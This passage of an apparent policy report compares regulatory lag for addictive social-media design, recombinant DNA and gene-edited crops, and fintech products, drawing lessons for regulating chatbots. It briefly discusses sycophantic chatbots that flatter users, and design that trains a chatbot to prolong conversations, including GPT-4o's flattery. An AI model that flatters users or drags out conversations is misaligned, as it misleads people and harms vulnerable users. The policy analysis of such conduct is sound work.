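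The cases closest to sycophancy concern addictive design, and none has reached a decision. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it issued a preliminary finding, a formal accusation that the company may answer. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission argues that these features constantly "reward" users with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and wants the company to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

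TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026)). A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of its parent, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported 2025 sales target of $186 billion. The Commission issued a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026 (NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026)). In November it issued another against TikTok, over the risk that its feed leads children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected that finding too (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)).

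The DSA's breadth explains part of the wait. Because the law refers to systemic risks and not to particular features, the Commission could apply it to infinite scroll, and later to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six weeks after the signing. But the Commission then had to establish that infinite scroll is a systemic risk, so it reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed experts on addiction and studied TikTok's internal documents. A statute banning infinite scroll for minors would have spared it most of this work, but would not have covered whatever replaced infinite scroll.

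### Injunctions against state laws

American states were faster than the EU or Britain to restrict children's use of social media directly. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Snap and YouTube, then sued in one state after another. It mainly argues that requiring age checks and parental consent violates the First Amendment by restricting users' access to lawful speech. While a case continues, a judge can issue an injunction barring the state from enforcing the law.

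Virginia's law, which set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, took effect on 1 January 2026, and a judge blocked it 57 days later (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and consent rules but let stand a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). Ohio won an appeal over its own consent law the same month (ABC News, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored*, 2026), but two months later it still could not enforce the law (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*, 2026).

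Florida's social media law was still in court more than two years after it was signed. The law, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in March 2024, bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A judge blocked it in 2025, an appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case, and on 14 October 2026 the appeals court overturned the order. White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*, reports that the judges thought the law would probably survive a full challenge. They considered it neutral about what anyone says because it applies only to platforms that combine algorithms with addictive features and heavy use by children. The lawsuit now returns to the lower court.

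A day later the same appeals court ruled for Georgia, for a different reason. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of one use of it. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that NetChoice had not even supplied a full list of its members that the law covered. The ruling leaves room for a better-documented challenge, so the law stands for now but could still be struck down.

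By autumn 2026 appeals courts were generally more favourable to the states than trial judges had been. If that continues, the injunctions will have delayed most of these laws without defeating them. Chatbot laws may have a harder time. New York's ban on flattery also depends on age checks, but it restricts a particular kind of message, and the Florida law survived partly because it did not single out messages in that way. The outcome will depend largely on how far courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

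### How the EU stopped TikTok Lite in two days

The Commission has shown that it can act much faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that gave users points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission demanded information on 17 April. On 22 April it opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures suspending the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself within two days. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promise to withdraw the rewards permanently from the EU.

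The rewards case involved the same company, law and worry about compulsive use as the infinite scroll case, which is still open after more than two and a half years. The two cases differed mostly in the feature involved. The rewards were a few weeks old and available in two countries, so TikTok could give them up with little loss, whereas infinite scroll is central to its product everywhere. As Collingridge would have predicted, control was easy while little depended on the technology. The Commission could act this early only because the DSA was already in force, so its speed in April 2024 depended on more than three years of earlier work.

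The case ended quickly but with a promise, so the Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive and gained no precedent against TikTok's main app.

A legislature can also act fast when it picks a narrow target that almost nobody will defend. The US Take It Down Act was introduced in June 2024 and signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Platforms had a year from signing to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups objected that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking it. Congress would struggle to act as quickly on flattery by AI models, because flattery is much harder to recognise than an intimate image and many users enjoy it.

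### Virginia's three lessons, and the dispute over harm

JCOTS, the Virginia commission, compared chatbots with social media and concluded that voluntary commitments by companies did little to prevent harm, that scientific evidence alone could not produce solutions in time for the people affected, and that a lack of public information and company data delayed intervention. By its account, states began to pass laws specifically on social media only within the past three years, and Congress has passed none.

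Critics answer that nobody has established how harmful social media is. If they are right, a slow response may have been sensible. In Masnick and Gellis's collection of posts on the NetChoice cases at the news site Techdirt, Masnick accuses the Ohio appeals court of relying on "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignoring substantial evidence that the picture is more complicated. JCOTS concedes much of this, citing a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies. The review found a small negative correlation between technology use and teenagers' well-being, but also a lot of weak and conflicting research.

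The objection weakens the lesson about voluntary commitments least. JCOTS bases that lesson on research and journalism that repeatedly showed the companies' safeguards did not work as intended. Whether a parental control works is a separate question from how social media affects the average teenager.

It is a stronger objection to the lesson about waiting for science. JCOTS replies that serious harm to some individuals has often been enough to justify regulating other unsafe products. This is reasonable, because an average can hide such harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that social media lowers the well-being of 1% of teenagers by 10 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, and has no effect on the rest. In a population of ten million teenagers, 100,000 would be badly affected, but the average would fall by only 0.1 points, or 0.0067 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance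 of detecting so small a difference, a study would need about 350,000 people in each of two groups (15.7 divided by 0.0067 squared).

The average would be just as flat if social media harmed nobody, so the example doesn't prove harm. It does show that larger studies of the average may never settle the question. It also suggests that safer default settings are easier to justify under uncertainty than bans. If a product doesn't harm 99% of its users, a ban takes a lot away from them, while a safer default takes away very little.

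The case against waiting for evidence before regulating is stronger for chatbots than for infinite scroll, which stayed the same while researchers studied it. JCOTS notes that the same chatbot can perform significantly differently in 2022 and 2024, so older findings may no longer be reliable.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that chatbots need effective regulation but objects to copying the rules used for social media. ITIF argues that age verification, vague definitions of harm and a narrative of "online addiction" worked badly for social media and would also inconvenience adults. Ofcom's disappointing result gives this argument some support. But ITIF objects only to particular rules, and JCOTS itself recommends targeting design features rather than content.

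The lesson about data holds up best, since better data would help whichever side is right about harm. Information about how platforms performed came out gradually through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. In one suit, New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and in another, a California court found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. JCOTS quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in many fields have exploited the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to delay accountability. The DSA let the Commission demand risk assessments and internal data directly from TikTok. The investigation was still slow, but it allowed the Commission to fault TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use that outside researchers can seldom measure, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

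## What does biotechnology show about early rules and outdated ones?

Biologists restricted some of their own genetic engineering in 1974, before it had harmed anyone, whereas governments began to regulate online platforms long after most people were using them. The United States issued guidelines for genetic engineering research in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, once the work looked safe. The laws for engineered plants and animals have been much harder to update, partly because many of them apply to a product based on how it was made, regardless of its traits.

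### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, such as a frog gene and bacterial DNA. By 1974 several groups were doing this in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of the scientists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread.

That July, eleven scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, asked their colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg and Singer recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that many scientists disliked the request, but all observed it.

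In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. The four levels of precaution ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended strict protection at first, with changes as scientists learned more about the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis on 23 June 1976.

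The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, about three months longer than New York's ban on chatbot flattery took. The response was fast because the pause held back the most worrying experiments while officials wrote the rules. The pause could not have lasted much longer. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was then director of the NIH, recalls that by spring 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He therefore issued the guidelines before completing an environmental impact statement, although his staff knew that opponents might sue over this. The final statement took another 16 months.

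Control was possible partly because few groups could do the work and most depended on the same funder. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other federal agencies imposed the NIH guidelines on the researchers they funded. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

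The scientists also broadly agreed on caution, though some prominent participants at Asilomar objected. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thinks the public trusted them because the people who wanted to do the experiments had raised the alarm themselves. The scientists had a personal reason for care, since an escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory workers first. They also preferred to write the rules themselves. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, none of which became law.

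### How the guidelines changed

The guidelines needed revision within six months. Their drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who thought the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely ever to cause an epidemic. The NIH had promised frequent revisions but had set no procedure for making them. Fredrickson describes the guidelines as "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

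The December 1978 version of the guidelines finally included a procedure for changing them. The NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met to discuss it in public, and the director then decided. The first revision had taken 30 months. With the procedure in place, the NIH reissued the guidelines four times in the next 40 months. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the host used in roughly 80% of studies.

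Nobody can show that the guidelines prevented an accident. Berg and Singer report that scientists ran millions of experiments over 20 years without any documented harm to public health, so the danger was probably slight from the start. The episode does show that strict early rules don't have to become permanent if an official can change them without a new statute.

Starting with strict rules also gave researchers a reason to study the risks, because evidence of safety could lead to looser restrictions on their experiments. Chatbot companies have mostly released products first and faced rules later, so a company that studies its own chatbot's sycophancy may only supply the grounds for a new restriction. Unsurprisingly, Virginia's commission found too little company data.

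### The Coordinated Framework and the salmon

When engineered products were ready to leave the laboratory, the Reagan administration chose to rely on existing statutes. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided products among agencies mainly by use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for most foods and all human drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency for microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture for plants. The framework argued that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and that no single statute could easily cover everything from vaccines to crops. The policy took about two years to prepare, which was quick for such a wide field.

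David Kingsbury, who led the scientific group behind it, said the government would regulate a product "as a product, not by the technique by which it is developed". But the Los Angeles Times' *5 Separate Agencies Remain but Review Period Speeded Up* also reported that adding genetic material to an organism would bring special review while altering existing material would not, so the technique still mattered. The old statutes also had gaps. Fogelman pointed out that the Federal Plant Pest Act applied only if an engineered organism harmed plants, so a threat to people or wildlife alone might have fallen outside it.

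The AquAdvantage salmon shows how awkwardly an old regulatory category can fit a new product. This Atlantic salmon carries a growth-hormone gene from a Chinook salmon and reaches market size in about half the usual time. The 1986 framework had put animals mainly under the Department of Agriculture, but the FDA reviewed the fish as an animal drug, reasoning that the added DNA changed how the animal's body worked. The developer, AquaBounty, first approached the FDA in 1995. The agency did not publish guidance on engineered animals until 2009, and it approved the salmon in November 2015.

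Political opposition and environmental review account for some of those 20 years, so the choice of statute was not the only cause. Still, a law written for veterinary medicines was not well suited to judging whether farmed fish might escape and breed with wild ones.

The problem extended beyond fish. Three decades after the framework, the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) still examined whether the next products would fit any of the agencies' categories.

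### A plant rule that lasted less than five years

The Department of Agriculture based its plant rules on its power to control plant pests. Under its late-1980s rules, an engineered plant generally needed a permit if its makers had used genetic material from a pest, such as the bacterium many laboratories use to carry genes into plants. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* explains that genome editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point, need not involve a pest. Two plants with the same new trait could therefore be regulated differently because their makers had used different tools.

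In May 2020 the department adopted a rule that focused more on the plant itself. For example, it exempted engineered plants with changes that conventional breeding could also achieve. The rule took full effect in October 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck it down. The court found the department's rulemaking process deficient, as Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* reports. Earlier permits remained valid, but new applications went back to the old system.

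The department began again in May 2026 by asking for public comment. In a passage that Bergeson & Campbell quote, it concedes that its rules take no "clear notice" of how far biotechnology has advanced since the late 1980s. It already had the power to revise them without a new statute, but it took more than 30 years to do so and lost the revision four and a half years later. Delegated power had worked much better for the NIH. Its guidelines bound researchers mainly as a condition of funding, and it had a simple procedure for changing them.

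### Ten years to change the EU's rules on gene editing

A 2001 EU directive required authorisation before anyone released a genetically modified organism. It exempted older methods, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause mutations and keep the useful ones. CRISPR, the best-known genome-editing tool, arrived in 2012. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer mutation techniques did not qualify for the exemption. Breeders then had to go through the full authorisation procedure to release a plant with one precise change, but not one with many random changes.

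A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for some of these plants. The Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023, nearly five years after the ruling, and the Parliament and Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. The new regulation entered into force a month later but will not apply until 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

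The European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation limits the size and number of their genetic changes and treats them much like ordinary plants. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and remain under the law on genetically modified organisms, with some adjustments.

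Technology moved faster than the law here, but people also disagreed about what the law should do. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing to protect "farmers, consumers and breeders". Seeds of category 1 plants will carry a label, but food made from them will be exempt from the labelling rules for genetically modified food. Some shoppers care how breeders made a plant even if its DNA is no different from an ordinary plant's, and a test of the final product doesn't account for that preference.

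### Rules about methods and rules about traits

A rule with a method trigger applies because of how a product was made, while a rule with a trait trigger applies because of what the product does. The table compares the two European laws with a hypothetical law on herbicide tolerance, a trait that lets farmers spray weeds without killing the crop.

| Plant | 2001 directive | 2026 regulation | Imaginary law on herbicide tolerance |
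|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant crop from conventional breeding | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Herbicide-tolerant crop from gene editing | Covered | Covered, in category 2 | Covered |
| Drought-tolerant crop from gene editing, with a change that breeding could produce | Covered | Mostly treated as an ordinary plant | Exempt |

The 2026 regulation is a compromise between the two approaches. According to its preamble, careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the regulation places extra duties only on edited herbicide-tolerant crops. It also names the techniques it covers, so the EU may have to legislate again if somebody invents a different way of editing plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that edited farm animals and microorganisms still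 have no regulatory route of their own.

Rules that depend on how a plant was made can also be hard to enforce. The preamble cites European laboratories' finding that no test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical. In that case, an inspector must rely on the breeder's records.

Rules about a method do have an advantage when a technology is new. In 1974 nobody knew which altered bacteria might be dangerous, but every laboratory knew whether it was making recombinant DNA, so a rule about the method was clear and could start at once. Such a rule becomes a problem when it stays in force after scientists have learned more about the risks. Berg and Singer complain that the early focus on new techniques led agencies to judge engineered plants more strictly than conventional ones that were likely to contain unknown genetic changes. They call this a "scientifically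 indefensible legacy". Both had championed the technology, but the Department of Agriculture reached a similar view after decades of reviews, saying in a 2026 request that engineered plants had not shown a materially different set of risks.

The same choice arises for AI. If a law covered chatbots that learn from human ratings, a company would know at once whether its own chatbot was covered. But an inspector who talked to two equally flattering chatbots could not tell which one had learned from ratings and was therefore covered.

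New York's S9051B avoids this problem by listing behaviours, although it applies only to generative AI and would not cover a chatbot built on other technology. The AI Act's computing threshold is closer to a method trigger, because it measures the amount of computation used to train a model.

Legislators who write a rule about a behaviour, such as flattery by an AI model, have to define that behaviour. Flattery is harder to test for than herbicide tolerance, which an inspector can check by spraying a plant. If the rule names a technique instead, the NIH's experience suggests that it should include a quick amendment procedure from the start.

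### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The NIH could exclude a laboratory from most recombinant DNA work by refusing to fund it. No public funder has that power over the companies that make chatbots, because they pay for their own development. Governments can still restrict access to their markets, but this usually requires a law, which causes the delay that the NIH avoided. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest is strong, as it is among companies that compete for users. The biologists gave up some experiments for a while, but a chatbot company that paused alone could lose customers to its rivals.

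The possible harms also differed. The biologists feared an epidemic, which would have been obvious and terrible, and they could test that risk by checking whether their bacteria survived outside the laboratory. A sycophantic chatbot may harm a few people badly and many others slightly, often without their noticing. Its developers are not especially exposed to the danger, and millions of people are already using the product while researchers study it. A pause like the one in 1974 would be easier to arrange for a chatbot feature that no company has released yet.

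Engineered plants and animals also change slowly. The salmon that the FDA approved in 2015 descended from a fish that scientists had engineered in 1989, so even after a 20-year review the agency was judging essentially the same product. At OpenAI's earlier pace of one personality update every ten weeks, a chatbot would go through about 104 updates in 20 years, and 13 even in the 30 months when the NIH guidelines did not change. If regulators approved each version of a chatbot separately, as the FDA approved the salmon, they would always be reviewing a version that its maker had already replaced.

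The 2026 regulation contains a partial answer. Once a plant has category 1 status, its conventionally bred offspring keep that status without a new check, but a breeder who edits the plant again must submit a new application. A chatbot rule could likewise let minor updates inherit an approval and require a fresh test after retraining, much as medical device regulators let makers get some later changes approved in advance. Deciding which updates are minor would be harder for chatbots, because a small change can alter behaviour a great deal. OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's flattery in one night by rewriting its standing instructions, and a company could add flattery in the same way.

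## What does financial technology show about lag under an existing regulator?

Financial regulators can license firms, inspect their records and write binding rules without a new statute, powers that few governments have over chatbots. These powers led to quick action mainly when a new product already fell within the regulator's remit. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, banned the sale of one risky product to ordinary investors within 180 days of gaining the power to do so. Britain took 65 months to bring buy-now-pay-later loans under its regulator, although the regulator had agreed from the start that they needed regulating.

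Lawyers call the limit of a regulator's remit the regulatory perimeter. A firm needs authorisation only for activities inside it. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described the perimeter as "being constantly tested" in City AM's *FCA reviews regulatory coverage following collapse of London Capital & Finance*.

### Buy-now-pay-later credit in Britain

A buy-now-pay-later lender pays the shop at once, and the shopper repays the lender in instalments, usually without interest. The lender earns mainly from a fee that the shop pays. British lenders could do this without authorisation because of a 1989 exemption. According to the FCA's *The Woolard Review* (2021), the exemption was meant only for short-term deferral of invoices. It at first covered credit repaid in up to four instalments. The limit rose to 12 when the FCA took over regulation of consumer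 credit in 2014, which widened the gap in the law shortly before a new industry began to use it.

Woolard found that the main lenders handled £2.7 billion of transactions in 2020 and that their business nearly quadrupled during the year. One large bank found that 10% of the 677,000 customers who paid two of these lenders in November 2020 exceeded their overdraft limits that month. A shopper refused by one lender could try another, since most lenders did not report their loans to credit agencies. The FCA struggled even to estimate the size of the market, because the lenders were outside its remit.

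Woolard asked for a change in the law "as a matter of urgency" on 2 February 2021. The FCA's board agreed at once and wrote to the Treasury, which had the power to change the regulatory perimeter. The Treasury could narrow the exemption by statutory instrument, a kind of delegated legislation that ministers draft and Parliament approves. Even without the need for a new Act of Parliament, the change took 53 months.

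HM Treasury's *Regulation of Buy-Now, Pay-Later* (2025) lists consultations in October 2021, February 2023 and October 2024. The second included a draft law, but in July 2023 ministers were reportedly about to shelve the plans, partly because they feared some of the biggest lenders would leave the country (City AM's *Plans to shelve buy-now pay-later rules ‘incredibly concerning’, says Which?*). Consumer groups replied in Citizens Advice's *Buy Now Pay Later regulation* (2023) that the government could act swiftly because the draft already existed. Parliament dissolved in May 2024 before ministers had put the law forward, and the next government made the law on 14 July 2025.

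The FCA then needed only a year to start supervising the lenders. It consulted, published its final rules after 212 days and began supervision 154 days later, on 15 July 2026. Lenders must now check that borrowers can afford to repay and comply with the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general requirement to deliver good outcomes for customers. The government let unlicensed firms register for temporary permission and keep lending while the FCA considered their applications, so that the FCA would not have to assess every lender before the start date.

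By then the market was much larger. The FCA's *PS26/1* (2026) put lending at £60 million in 2017 and more than £13 billion in 2024, and Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026) counted 11 million adult users. The delay had little to do with technology, because the product hardly changed while ministers hesitated.

The FCA still had some power in the meantime. In February 2022, about a year after Woolard's report, it used general consumer law to make four lenders rewrite potentially unfair contract terms (A&O Shearman's *UK Regulator Drives Changes to Terms of Buy Now, Pay Later Firms* (2022)). Three of them also agreed to refund some late fees, according to the FCA. But that law deals with the fairness of a contract, and a fair contract can still be for a loan the borrower can't afford.

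The new rules still exempt shops that offer instalments themselves, without an outside lender, because builders, gyms and sellers of season tickets rely on the same exemption. Lenders and consumer groups warned the Treasury that large online retailers might start using it to offer unregulated credit on a large scale. The Treasury saw no sign of this and promised to watch for it.

### Crypto-assets

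The Bitcoin network began operating in January 2009. Its currency has no issuer, whereas securities law generally assumes that a company issued the asset and can be held responsible for it. The harm to customers became hard to overlook in February 2014, when Mt. Gox, then the largest Bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt after losing hundreds of thousands of their bitcoins.

The European Commission proposed a general law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), in September 2020, after Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra had alarmed governments. MiCA entered into force in June 2023 and applied in full from 30 December 2024. The proposal came 79 months after Mt. Gox failed, and the law took another 51 months to pass and take full effect. European securities law already covered tokens that resembled shares or bonds, but not Bitcoin or most of the exchanges that sold it.

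In the United States, two existing regulators disagreed about whose rules applied to crypto tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission treated Bitcoin as a commodity from 2015. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that many other tokens were securities under a 1946 Supreme Court test, which covers arrangements where people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the work of others. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP. Two and a half years later, a judge decided that Ripple had sold XRP as a security to institutions but not to the public on exchanges.

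Congress settled part of this dispute with the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The Act covers stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens. Under the Act, payment stablecoins from licensed issuers are neither securities nor commodities. It became law 38 months after the collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin without such reserves, and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

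### Peer-to-peer lending in China

A peer-to-peer lending platform introduces people with savings to people who want loans. In its pure form, it only provides information and collects a fee, and the saver bears the loss if a borrower defaults. In *FinTech developments, challenges and supervision in China* (2020), Guo, then the country's chief banking regulator, said that many Chinese platforms had also engaged in lending and wealth management. Some guaranteed savers' money, which made them resemble banks without a bank's reserves.

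Suppose a hypothetical platform guarantees 100 million yuan of loans and earns 3 million in fees. If 10% of the loans fail, it owes savers 10 million but has only 3 million to pay them. It can stay open as long as new savers bring in the other 7 million, so outsiders may not notice the shortfall until people stop joining.

China had a strong banking regulator throughout, but for years no national agency was clearly responsible for peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms, which claimed only to provide information. The first platforms opened around 2007, the government made the banking regulator responsible for them in 2015, and detailed national rules followed in August 2016. The industry had already peaked in November 2015, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). Guo counted more than 5,000 platforms at the peak and more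 than 10,000 over the industry's life. A South China Morning Post report on the crackdown puts the peak nearer 6,000.

Peer-to-peer lending remained risky after the government wrote rules for it. Pinsent Masons reported that the government postponed provisions that would have banned guarantees, capped the size of loans and made platforms keep savers' money with a custodian bank. In mid-2018 platforms failed in large numbers. Outstanding loans fell from 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018 to 541 billion in November 2019, when 456 platforms were left (Han 2019, *China’s Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking*). The government then gave the survivors two years to become small-loan companies (South China Morning Post, *P2P*). By mid-November 2020, none was still operating as a peer-to-peer platform.

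Savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion) in August 2020. Police had recovered a little over 80 billion yuan by the following February. Caixin Global (2020) put the number of investors at 50 million at the peak, so the unpaid debt averaged about 16,000 yuan per investor, though individual losses certainly varied.

Delay also made intervention more dangerous. A ban on guarantees in 2010 would have affected a few small companies. By 2016, many platforms needed money from new savers to repay old ones, so a crackdown that scared savers away could bring down the platforms and wipe out the savings it was meant to protect.

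### Emergency powers over financial products

ESMA gained the power to restrict or ban financial products on 3 January 2018 (FMA, the Austrian regulator). It first used the power on binary options and contracts for differences. A binary option pays a fixed sum if, say, the euro is above a certain price at noon, and nothing otherwise. A contract for differences pays the change in an asset's price, usually with leverage. With 30:1 leverage, a customer with €100 takes on the gains and losses of €3,000 of currency, so a 3.3% fall wipes out the €100.

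National regulators had found that 74% to 89% of customer accounts trading contracts for differences typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client (ESMA, 2018). ESMA asked for evidence on 18 January, closed the call 18 days later and agreed its measures on 23 March. A ban on selling binary options to ordinary investors began on 2 July, and limits on contracts for differences followed on 1 August. Each measure expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it (Shearman & Sterling), and ESMA renewed them into 2019.

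The limits included a 2:1 cap on leverage for contracts based on cryptocurrencies. ESMA could restrict bets on the price of Bitcoin more than six years before MiCA applied to the exchanges where people bought it, because contracts for differences were already regulated, whatever asset they followed.

Moving this fast appears to have weakened the consultation. ESMA received almost 18,500 responses to its call for evidence and went ahead largely as planned, which Latham & Watkins' *First Use of ESMA Temporary Product Intervention Measures* says suggests that the consultation was "a mere formality". The 180 days also exclude a long period of preparation, since the FMA had long warned about these products and the EU had passed the law that gave ESMA this power in 2014.

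The FCA moved faster still against speculative mini-bonds, which companies sold to the public to fund loans or property schemes. It announced a ban on mass marketing on 26 November 2019 (Simmons & Simmons' *FCA announces temporary intervention on the marketing of speculative mini-bonds* (2019)). The ban took effect 36 days later, without consultation, and lasted a year while the FCA prepared permanent rules. It came too late for the customers of London Capital & Finance, which had failed 300 days before the announcement after selling £237 million of bonds to 11,625 people. The FCA had limited powers over the usually unauthorised companies that issued such bonds, so it restricted the authorised firms that promoted them or approved their advertisements.

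| Product | Start and end of the count | Total | Longest interval | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-now-pay-later, UK | Woolard's report (February 2021) to supervision (July 2026) | 65 months | Enactment, 53 months | Ministers slow to narrow an exemption |
| Crypto-assets, EU | Failure of Mt. Gox (February 2014) to full application of MiCA (December 2024) | 130 months | Recognition, 79 months | Assets outside existing categories |
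| Stablecoins, US | Collapse of TerraUSD (May 2022) to latest start of the GENIUS Act (January 2027) | 56 months | Recognition and enactment, 38 months | Dispute over which rules applied |
| Peer-to-peer lending, China | First platforms (about 2007) to national rules (August 2016) | about 9 years | Recognition, about 8 years | No national agency clearly responsible |
| Binary options, EU | ESMA gains its power (January 2018) to ban (July 2018) | 6 months | Detailed rules, about 5 months | Evidence, drafting and adoption |

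### Borrowed credibility and protected incumbents

Earlier regulation can make a bad product look respectable. The *Gloster Report*, a Treasury-ordered inquiry by the former judge Elizabeth Gloster, found that London Capital & Finance held an FCA authorisation, but that issuing its bonds was not a regulated activity. The FCA had received calls alleging fraud at the company. Gloster concluded that the FCA paid too little attention to the company's unregulated business, while the company used its regulated status (Private Banker International). The FCA later set out to withdraw firms' unused permissions, because some firms kept them "purely to add credibility to their unregulated activities" (FCA's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*).

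This is good evidence against licensing one part of a business and ignoring the rest, but weaker evidence for not regulating at all, because people may trust an unregulated product anyway. In a small study of just over 40 people, Woolard's researchers found that participants thought buy-now-pay-later loans were regulated when they were not.

Regulation may also protect established firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. On the day the British regime began, Vidal (2026), in *BNPL regulation is proof that industry and regulators can work together successfully*, welcomed it on behalf of Clearpay, one of the largest lenders. Lenders had pressed the Treasury to extend the rules to shops that competed with them. They may have been acting out of self-interest, but consumer groups shared their worry about shops, and ministers had earlier feared that the rules would drive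 the big lenders away. The British case does not show whether the rules kept smaller competitors out.

### A perimeter for chatbots

Most jurisdictions let a company offer a chatbot without a licence, so no supervisor can threaten to revoke one. Supervisors also don't routinely see how chatbots behave towards users. The EU is a partial exception because the Commission has powers under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

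Access to data may matter more than the licence itself. ESMA could act within months because national regulators could count the accounts that lost money. A supervisor that could read a random sample of anonymised conversations could measure sycophancy in a similar way. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies were sycophantic. A sample of 10,000 would measure that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, precisely enough to notice if an update raised it to 3%. Cost is not the main obstacle, because the sample is tiny beside the number of conversations a large company handles each day. The supervisor would first need a workable definition of sycophancy and a way to protect users' privacy.

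Where lawmakers draw the boundary will matter too. A law limited to products sold as companions would give companies a reason to call them assistants, much as Chinese lenders called themselves information services. New York's S9051B largely avoids this problem because it is not limited to companion products. But its exemption for customer service bots resembles Britain's exemption for shops. A retailer could give its service bot a warm personality and a memory of past chats, and the attorney general would have to argue that the bot no longer qualified for the exemption.

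An emergency power could help when a company refuses to withdraw a harmful feature. At OpenAI's earlier pace of one personality update every ten weeks, ESMA's 180 days would span two or three updates, compared with 28 in the time Britain took to regulate buy-now-pay-later. Even ESMA's pace would have been far too slow for the GPT-4o update, but it would be fast enough for a lasting design choice, such as training a chatbot to prolong conversations.

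## Do regulatory sandboxes help regulators learn in time?

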